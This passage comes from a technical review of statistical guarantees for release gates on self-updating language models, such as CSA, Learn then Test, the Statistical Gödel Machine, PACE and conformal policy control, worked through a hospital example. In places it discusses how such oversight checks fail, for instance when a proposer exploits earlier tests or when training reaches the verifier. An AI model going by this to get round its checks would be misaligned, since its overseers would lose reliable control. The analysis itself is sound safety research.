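| MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 800 | 40% | 53.3% (32.2%) | 6.2% (23.4%) | None |
| MedQA, Med42-8B | 2,000 | 25% | 52.0% (19.8%) | 14.2% (4.8%) | 2.8% (1.0%) |
| HEAD-QA, Med42-8B | 4,000 | 30% | 90.9% (27.2%) | 37.8% (11.0%) | 16.5% (4.8%) |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.2-3B | 2,000 | 15% | 64.7% (10.1%) | 62.0% (8.1%) | 11.5% (1.4%) |
| CaseHOLD, Saul-7B | 1,500 | 35% | 59.7% (28.5%) | 26.4% (11.4%) | 9.9% (4.3%) |

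None of these three methods had a violation in any replication. CSA released more than half of the answers in every setting, and its advantage over Learn then Test ranged from slight on ARC-Challenge to nearly ninefold on MATH. On HEAD-QA, CSA released nothing when the limit was 20% or 25%.

The low failure rates of the offline methods are probably an artefact of averaging. On CaseHOLD, a set of legal questions, conformal risk control, Learn then Test and ConfFact released 9.9%, 26.4% and 33.0% of the answers, with failure rates of 4.3%, 11.4% and 14.3%. These figures are almost exactly 15%, 40% and 50% of the same two numbers, a 66% release rate and a 28.5% failure rate. The three methods probably used the same threshold in 3, 8 and 10 of the 20 replications respectively and released nothing in the others, which were counted as having a failure rate of zero. If so, when Learn then Test released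 any answers, its failure rate was the same as CSA's and only 6.5 points below the limit, instead of the 23.6 points implied by the table.

### What counts as a violation

Khosravi and Huo define a violation in two ways. In the four newer live settings, it means the running failure rate rose above the limit at some point. In the MATH setting, the rate had to exceed the limit plus an allowance that shrinks as more answers go out. Their total of zero violations in 100 live replications combines results from the two definitions.

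The difference matters because on MATH the highest running failure rate under CSA was 57.7%, against a limit of 40%, so at least one replication was a violation by the first definition. In the same table, a gate with a fixed threshold peaked at 44.4% and had violations in 12 of its 20 replications. A single allowance that shrinks like 1/√N cannot cover CSA's peak and still leave those 12 violations. It would have to be at least 17.7 points after 500 released answers to cover CSA's peak, so it would still be more than 6 points after 4,000, too large for a peak of 44.4% to count as a violation.

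Both definitions exclude the first 500 released answers in each replication. At 400 answers a week, the hospital would release its 500th answer in its second week, so both definitions miss the early cluster of failures that motivates the method. In one check on the MedQA benchmark, reducing the exclusion to 100 answers raised CSA's peak from 12.4% to 14.9%, still well below the 20% limit. But on MATH with a 20% limit, CSA released only 172 answers per replication on average, so most replications probably ended before the counting began.

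### Reordered streams and missing verdicts

Khosravi and Huo also arranged recorded answers in unfavourable orders, for example with easy questions first and hard ones last. They call the 16 cases adversarial, though three are ordinary random orderings. Twelve cases use MedQA at limits of 5%, 10% and 20%, and four use GSM8K at 5%. Each case has ten replications.

Here the offline methods exceeded the limit, Learn then Test in 40 of 160 streams and conformal risk control in 36, while CSA exceeded it in none. On MedQA at 20%, Learn then Test failed in every replication of all three non-random orderings. This is good evidence that a threshold set on earlier data can fail when the mix of questions changes. CSA released nothing in nine of the 16 cases, which contradicts the abstract's claim that it avoided refusal in every case.

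The orderings come from sorting the answers by their calibrated scores. They affect the point at which each score appears, but an answer with a given score keeps the same verdict. A joint update can change both the verdicts and the scores.

The results are less favourable when verdicts are scarce. In a test on 200 MATH problems with a 40% limit, the verifier checked only a random fraction of the answers. Each setting had 20 replications of 2,000 rounds.

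| Share checked | First certificate (rounds) | Answers released | Average failure rate | Replications with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 92.8% | 30.7% | 1 of 20 |
| 50% | 138 | 86.1% | 29.1% | 3 of 20 |
| 20% | 312 | 70.6% | 24.7% | 6 of 20 |
| 10% | 705 | 46.7% | 17.8% | 6 of 20 |

Halving the share of answers checked doubled the wait for a first certificate, and checking a tenth of them made the wait ten times as long, in line with the theorem. Average risk stayed controlled at every level of checking, but 16 of the 80 replications had a violation, including one in which the verifier checked every answer. Khosravi and Huo's conclusion that risk stayed controlled at every level is therefore true only of the averages.

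These violations are consistent with the theorem, which permits an error in up to 20% of runs at δ = 10%. At that rate, six or more violations in 20 runs would occur about a fifth of the time. If the table counts any crossing of the bare limit, the theorem does not rule them out at all. But they show that the method does not always achieve the zero violations reported in the other tables. CSA also had violations on simulated streams modelled on eight published checkpoints of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Khosravi and Huo describe these as close to the theoretical rate but give no count.

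### Whether any experiment tested a joint update

In the eight benchmarks and the 16 reordered cases, neither the policy nor the scorer changed. Khosravi and Huo fitted the scorer once on the calibration set and froze it. One stress test made the scorer worse by adding a bias to every score, but the bias stayed constant for the whole run.

The policy did change in the live settings, and the score changed with it because it came from the policy's own samples. But nobody refitted a scorer on recent verdicts, so these runs don't cover the mismatch between a refitted scorer and a newly replaced model. The gate also did not affect training, since each LoRA update used all the accepted answers, whether or not CSA would have released them. In a hospital where pharmacists check only released answers, the threshold would affect what the model learns next.

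The shuffled replay removed most of the drift between versions. The resulting stream is close to exchangeable, so standard theory predicts the lack of failures by Learn then Test and conformal risk control in the live settings. That result neither supports nor undermines the claim that a test on old outputs becomes invalid after an update. The 100 replications also come from only five training runs, so they give little information about how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

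The premise that safe thresholds stay safe has even less support. Khosravi and Huo report checking it in only one live setting, MATH, the shortest. There, the estimated frontier fell after three of seven updates, and the losses in pass rate near it summed to about 0.40. They suggest using this sum as the drift allowance ν, but that would give a bound of 40% + 40% = 80% before any allowance for chance, well above the 51% failure rate from releasing every answer. They set ν to zero in the live experiments and report that this was enough.

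Much of the 0.40 may be noise, but a noisy figure doesn't confirm the premise either. The HEAD-QA run, which had 39 updates, would have been a better test.

A direct experiment would keep the answers in their original order and retrain the scorer together with the policy. It would certify a threshold with Learn then Test on early outputs, apply it unchanged to outputs from later versions, and run CSA on the same stream. Each question would count once, and several independent training runs would show how often each method fails.

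Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The CSA paper is still in its first version, from May 2026, and seems to have no independent replication or critique. Related methods have appeared separately. *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* (2026) also runs a betting test for each candidate threshold, to decide which questions a model without extended reasoning can handle. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026), by Guo, Prinster and colleagues, covers policies that learn from the data they collect, and does not cite CSA. Its simpler tasks, such as breast cancer diagnosis, include real updates from feedback. For the language-model test, the researchers instead stepped through checkpoints fixed in advance, and they state that this does not reproduce the feedback between a policy and its data.

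## Other routes to a guarantee: fresh tests, reweighting and uniform bounds

An operator who doubts that a safe threshold will stay safe after an update can test each version before release, reweight old outputs to represent the new policy, or use a bound that holds for every scorer that training could produce.

### A fresh test for every version

The argument against post-hoc tests applies only when users receive outputs from a different policy and scorer than the ones tested. The hospital can avoid this by testing the version it is about to install. It copies π_k and S_k, freezes the copies, and has them answer questions that nobody has used for training or testing. If the released answers pass the test, the copies go into service and stay unchanged until another certified version replaces them. Training can continue on a separate copy. Because the test evaluates the policy and scorer together,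 it doesn't matter which of them the update changed.

The main cost is labelled data. After a test the hospital may train on the verdicts, but the next version then needs new questions. Each test also uses part of the error budget. Suppose the limit is 5% and 3% of the released test answers fail, a margin of 2 points. Hoeffding's inequality then requires

n = ln(1/δ_k) / (2 × 0.02²)

released answers for version k, where δ_k is that version's share of the budget. With δ = 0.05 and shares of 6δ/(π²k²), the first version needs about 4,400 and the hundredth about 15,900. Together, the first hundred versions need about 1.35 million. At a release rate of 40%, the hospital must check two and a half times as many questions if it can't tell in advance which answers the gate will release.

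The growth is slow because n depends on the logarithm of the share. A hospital that commits to exactly 100 versions can give each an equal share, and then needs 9,500 answers per version. The Chernoff bound, which is sharper for rare failures, reduces the 4,400 to about 720 and the 15,900 to about 2,600. Even so, a hospital that updates weekly may prefer to certify only one version a month.

### The theorem of the Statistical Gödel Machine

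In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test. Let s_k be the version in use before the k-th test, c_k the candidate, and U(s) the average score of version s on a fixed distribution of tasks. The null hypothesis H_k is that U(c_k) ≤ U(s_k), so the candidate is no improvement. Let G_k be everything known before the test data arrive, including c_k and δ_k. The theorem has two conditions:

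- If H_k is true, the probability of accepting c_k, given G_k, is at most δ_k.
- In every possible history, the shares δ_k add up to at most δ.

The probability of ever accepting a candidate that is no improvement is then at most δ. This is because G_k determines whether H_k is true, even though nobody knows the answer, so the probability that H_k is true and the test accepts c_k is at most the expected value of δ_k. These expected values add up to at most δ. The tests need not be independent, and each candidate may depend on all earlier results.

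For the hospital, H_k would be "the selective risk of c_k is above 5%", and the proof stays the same. Wu and colleagues' own null only guarantees that later versions are better than earlier ones, so a system that starts with a risk of 20% could improve many times and still exceed the agreed 5%.

The theorem requires the verifier, the test data and the record of spent budget to stay out of the training run's reach. The scorer in the release gate may change because it is part of the candidate. If the hospital changes the verifier, say, by adding a check against a new guideline, Wu and colleagues require a separate argument for the changed verifier. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) similarly recommends continual validation when the tasks or the evaluator drift.

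### What the experiments show about the budget

In the first experiment, the system chose how many intervals to use in Simpson's rule, a method for computing integrals. In each of 2,000 runs, it started with 16 intervals and received 40 proposals. Its score was the share of 36 integrals it computed to within 0.001.

| Acceptance rule | Runs with a bad update | Final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
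| Accept if better on eight samples | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Test each candidate at 5% | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Divide 5% over all tests | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

Testing each candidate removed the bad updates but took 8.2 times as many comparisons as the eight-sample rule. Dividing the budget raised this to 8.9 times with no further benefit here. With a stricter tolerance of 0.0001, even the eight-sample rule made no bad updates, so the extra comparisons didn't help.

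In a simulation with known effects, the division lowered the share of runs with a bad update from between 3.4% and 4.0% to at most 0.2%, but almost all of the prevented errors were updates with no effect. When the largest available improvements were small, it also reduced the number of helpful updates accepted per run from 1.30 to 0.32.

Wu and colleagues also trained an image classifier on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The first candidate beat the current model by 11.9 points on 25,000 random draws from a confirmation pool, so the system installed it. The second had looked 0.4 points better during development but did no better in confirmation, so the system kept the current model. On 12,804 held-out images, the second candidate was only 0.04 points better than its parent. The run shows the procedure working on a model in training, but one run with two decisions is too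 little to measure an error rate. The revised paper treats earlier learning results as exploratory, partly because the bounds shown for some of them did not support the updates the system had reportedly accepted.

Both confirmation tests drew from the same 49,968 images. This is valid for measuring accuracy on that pool, because each candidate was fixed before its random draws. A model that had memorised the pool would also pass, correctly, since it would be more accurate on those images. The hospital can't reuse a pool this way because it cares about accuracy on new questions.

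If the test size is fixed, updates eventually stop. Wu and colleagues prove that when each test uses at most N better-or-worse observations, the expected number of accepted updates over an unlimited run is at most 2^N × δ, which is finite. For N = 512, the bound is far too large to predict when updates will stop. Using larger tests for later versions can avoid this limit. A run can also stall because nobody proposes a good update. According to Wu and colleagues, *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) analyses that problem separately from certification.

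### Two gates with weaker guarantees

PACE, which Gao and colleagues compared with TRUST in their experiments, saves data by reusing its test problems. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applied the method to agents that edit their own prompts. The old and new prompts attempt the same problems. The evidence for the edit is multiplied by 1.5 for each problem that only the new prompt solves and by 0.5 for each that only the old one solves. PACE accepts the edit when the evidence reaches 20, which takes eight wins for the new prompt if there are no losses.

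In one experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction for the agent to remove. A greedy rule accepted about three edits per run, of which 30% to 42% did not help. PACE accepted only the removal of the planted instruction, as did an ordinary paired test with a fixed sample size. In a second experiment, where no real gain was available, the greedy rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. PACE accepted about two edits in total across nine runs, and both appear to have been false acceptances.

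PACE doesn't cap the chance of error over the whole run, so if each useless edit had a 5% chance of acceptance, five out of 100 would be accepted on average. The proof also assumes that each comparison is fair given the past, which can fail if the proposer has learned from the same 40 problems. ZayxShawn acknowledges both limits and treats the effect of reusing the problems as an empirical question. At one setting, a correction for the whole run was so strict that it missed the real improvement.

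*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) divides an error budget over an unlimited series of edits. Its system, SEA, freezes the language model and changes only the software around it and the choice among short strategy instructions. SEA's gate runs the old and new software on the same tasks, takes a lower confidence bound on the gain, and subtracts an allowance for the shift the edit causes. Each component comes from published theory, but Sengupta states that nobody has proved the combination safe. The proposer may exploit earlier tests, and the allowance depends on a sensitivity constant that no one can estimate with a guarantee during the run.

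The experiments provide no evidence on the gate's error rate. With GPT-5.5, the full system solved 34 of 52 real software problems, and a control without the algorithms solved 29. But the full system ran with the gate switched off, because one round of gating took about 90 minutes. In a separate run with only the gate switched on, the gate accepted no edits, so the agent ran in the control configuration. It solved 36 problems, seven more than the first control run, which is a larger difference than the five problems between the full system and the control.

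### Reweighting the old answers

Reweighting can transfer a guarantee from one distribution to another if the operator knows how the two differ. A hospital that controls both policies can compute how likely each one was to produce a given answer.

Suppose the old policy gives short answers half the time and long answers the other half. Short answers fail 2% of the time and long ones 8%, so the risk is 5%. The new policy gives short answers 80% of the time. If nothing else changes, the hospital can work out the new risk without collecting new answers, by giving each logged short answer a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each long one a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted failure rate is 3.2%.

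Real answers have many tokens, and the weight of an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the new policy makes every token of a 250-token answer just 2% more likely, the weight is 1.02^250, or about 141. A few answers can then dominate the estimate. An answer that the old policy would never have written can't appear in the log.

Training on logged verdicts also tends to make the estimate too low, because it makes the answers that passed more likely and so raises their weights. This is a case of feedback covariate shift, in which the data used for the estimate also helped determine the policy under evaluation.

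Permutation weights are meant to correct for this. Each output's weight is the probability that it came last, given the unordered set of logged outputs and the future one. Suppose the set contains one short and one long answer, and the policies are those above. "Long, then short" has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and "short, then long" has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the short answer gets a weight of 0.4/0.5 = 80%. When policies learn from earlier outputs, each order would also have led to different policies. Guo and colleagues point out that exact weights would require retraining the policy for the beginning of every possible order. With 100 logged outputs there are 101 factorial orders, so every practical method approximates the weights.

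### Conformal Policy Control

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use the weights to decide how far a new policy may depart from an old one.

1. The operator starts with a safe policy π_0, whose risk is known to be at most α, and collects its outputs and their losses.
2. Training produces a new policy π_t, in any way the operator likes.
3. For a cap β, the deployed policy gives each output a probability proportional to the smaller of π_t and β × π_0. If π_0 gives an answer 1% and π_t gives it 10%, a cap of 3 reduces this to 3% before rescaling.
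4. The operator raises β from a very low value, where the deployed policy is the same as π_0. At each value, the program computes the weighted average loss, counting the unseen output as the worst possible loss B. It stops at the last value before this average exceeds α.

Searching upwards from the safe end means that the loss need not rise steadily with β. With exact weights, the expected loss of the deployed policy is at most

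α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε is the average relative change in β when one calibration output replaces another. With α = 5%, B = 1 and ε = 2%, the bound is 6.9%. Like conformal risk control, the theorem limits only an average over calibration sets.

In practice, Prinster and colleagues treat all past policies as one mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples, but the theorem does not cover these approximations. They tested the method on three tabular datasets, where a model chose its own training examples and at most 20% of its choices were allowed to violate a constraint. The method kept violations within the limit on all three datasets, and in some cases the model ended up more accurate than one without the limit.

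They also trained a language model with 14 million parameters to design sequences of 32 tokens, updating it on feedback about its own outputs. Without control, over 80% of its outputs were soon invalid. The method kept the invalid share close to the chosen limit, and limits above 60% slightly improved the search because fewer trials were wasted. This is a real feedback loop with a language model, but a 60% limit is far looser than the hospital's 5%.

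The safe policy has to answer questions, because a policy that always refuses produces no answers to reweight. The hospital could use a version that has passed a fresh test for this, and can return to it if it later finds no acceptable β.

### A guarantee with high probability

Guo and colleagues aim for the hospital's kind of guarantee, that the deployed policy itself is likely to be safe. They approximate the permutation weights with the Sinkhorn algorithm. The algorithm starts with a table of the probability each policy gives each output, then alternately rescales the rows and columns until every row and column adds up to 1.

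They then estimate the risk of every policy on a finite list and add a safety margin. To set the margin, a program multiplies each output's contribution to the error by random noise and records the largest total error across the list. It repeats this many times and takes the value that the largest error exceeds in only a fraction δ of the repetitions. If no policy passes, the operator deploys the known safe one. As the stream grows, the limiting probability that the deployed policy's risk exceeds α is at most δ. The method gives no bound for a stream of any particular length, such as the hospital's first month.

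In the breast cancer task, the limit was 4% missed cancers, with δ = 10%. Learning started from 50 cases and added 20 per round. A stock-picking task had a limit of 10% and started from 300 cases, adding 50 per round. Across 500 runs of each task, the method met its target and had the lowest risk of the methods compared. It did the same on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice safety questions, with a limit of 10% errors among answered questions and δ = 20%.

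The proof requires the policies' average squared distance from some reference policy to shrink to zero. A hospital that trains its model on new cases every week may never meet this condition. The proof also requires every policy to give every possible output at least some fixed minimum probability. A 250-token answer has more than 10^1,000 possible forms, so the minimum would be too small for the theory to be useful.

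### When the scorer changes too

Neither theorem covers a joint update of the policy and a separate scorer, because both assume that the distribution of the loss, given the prompt and output, stays fixed. This holds for the verifier's verdict but not for the event "released and failed", since the new scorer S_1 may release an answer that the old scorer S_0 withheld. If refusing to answer is one of the policy's own actions, the weights can account for a change in how often it refuses, but a strict threshold gives some actions zero probability.

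An extension seems possible if the hospital has verdicts on all logged answers and trains S_1 on other data. The hospital could apply S_1 to each logged answer, compute the increment A((1 − V) − α), and weight it for the change in policy, aiming to keep the average increment at or below zero. Neither paper proves a guarantee for this procedure.

### Bounds that hold for every scorer

A uniform bound covers a whole class of scorers at once, whereas Hoeffding's inequality covers only one picked beforehand. The uniform bound holds for whichever scorer in the class training selects, even if training used the same verdicts, so the scorer doesn't have to be predictable. The simplest example is the Bonferroni correction over all scorers that fit in a given number of bits.

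PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") replace the number of scorers with a distance from a starting guess. Before seeing the data, the operator chooses a prior P, a probability distribution over scorers. Training then produces another distribution Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every Q at once:

average risk under Q ≤ average observed risk under Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)).

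The proof extends Hoeffding's:

1. For one scorer h with risk r and observed risk r̂, the quantity exp(sn(r − r̂) − ns²/8) has a mean of at most 1.
2. Its average over the prior also has a mean of at most 1, because P doesn't depend on the data. By Markov's inequality, that average exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ.
3. For any Q, the average exponent under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average in step 2. This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, and it holds for all Q simultaneously.

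Dividing by sn and choosing the best s gives the square root above with ln(1/δ). The larger logarithm is needed because the best s is not known in advance.

The average in step 2 is a supermartingale as n grows, so Ville's inequality can replace Markov's and make the bound time-uniform. The bound also holds when the policy changes between rounds, if each scorer's average predictable risk replaces r. It then applies to a scorer trained on the whole log, but only on average over the policies that generated the log. The hospital still needs new answers for the next policy. If it has a bank of questions with reference answers, it can reuse those questions, mark the new policy's answers, and apply a uniform bound over pairs of policy and scorer.

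### Why the bound is loose for a large network

Suppose the scorer has a LoRA adapter with ten million weights. Let P and Q both be normal distributions with standard deviation σ for each weight. The KL divergence is then half the sum of the squared shifts, with each shift measured in units of σ. If training moves every weight by one σ, the divergence is 5 million nats.

Suppose also that the new scorer releases 4,000 of the 10,000 logged answers, with 120 failures. The 5% limit would allow 200 failures, so the average increment is (120 − 200)/10,000 = −0.008. A certificate requires the square root to be below 0.008, but it is √(5,000,000/20,000) = 15.8, about 2,000 times too large. The hospital would need 39 billion questions to bring it below 0.008. A betting version suited to rare failures would still need about a billion released answers.

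A larger σ lowers the divergence, but the bound then applies to scorers with that much noise added to their weights, which may ruin them. Sengupta keeps the class small by training only the probabilities of a few instructions, and notes that PAC-Bayes terms become useless in high dimensions. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises a related guardrail that lets an agent change itself only if the change improves validation results by more than a margin and the complexity of the class of possible versions stays below a cap.

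Complexity measures designed for independent data can also be too optimistic when a loop learns from its verdicts. This can happen even with thresholds on a single score, which are among the simplest classes for independent data. Suppose every answer fails with probability 50%, whatever its score. The first answer scores 0.5. The loop then places each new score halfway between the highest score that has passed and the lowest that has failed, using 0 and 1 as the starting limits. At the end, some threshold separates all the passes from all the failures, so that threshold has an observed risk of zero and a true risk of 50%.

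Sequential complexity, developed by Alexander Rakhlin, Karthik Sridharan and Ambuj Tewari, handles this case by measuring how well a class can fit random signs when each new input may depend on the earlier signs. For thresholds with unlimited precision, this measure does not shrink as data accumulate, so no uniform bound of this kind exists. A fixed list of 15 thresholds avoids the problem because the range of scores can be halved only a few times before it contains none of the listed thresholds.

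| Route | What may change | Data needed | What it guarantees | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh tests with a divided budget | Policy, scorer and threshold, between versions | New labelled questions for every version | With probability at least 1 − δ, no unsafe version ever passes | Questions or verifier change, or test questions leak into training |
| Reweighting, Prinster and colleagues | Policy | Outputs, losses and output probabilities from a safe policy and its successors | Expected loss at most α plus an instability term | Scorer or questions change, or the approximate weights are poor |
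| Reweighting, Guo and colleagues | Policy, if it settles down | The same, plus a known safe fallback | Probability of exceeding α at most δ, in the limit of a long stream | Policy keeps moving, or some outputs are too improbable |
| Uniform bounds | Scorer, even if trained on the same verdicts | Verdicts on all logged outputs, in numbers that grow with the class | With probability at least 1 − δ, a risk bound for every scorer at once | A new policy writes the answers, or the network is large |
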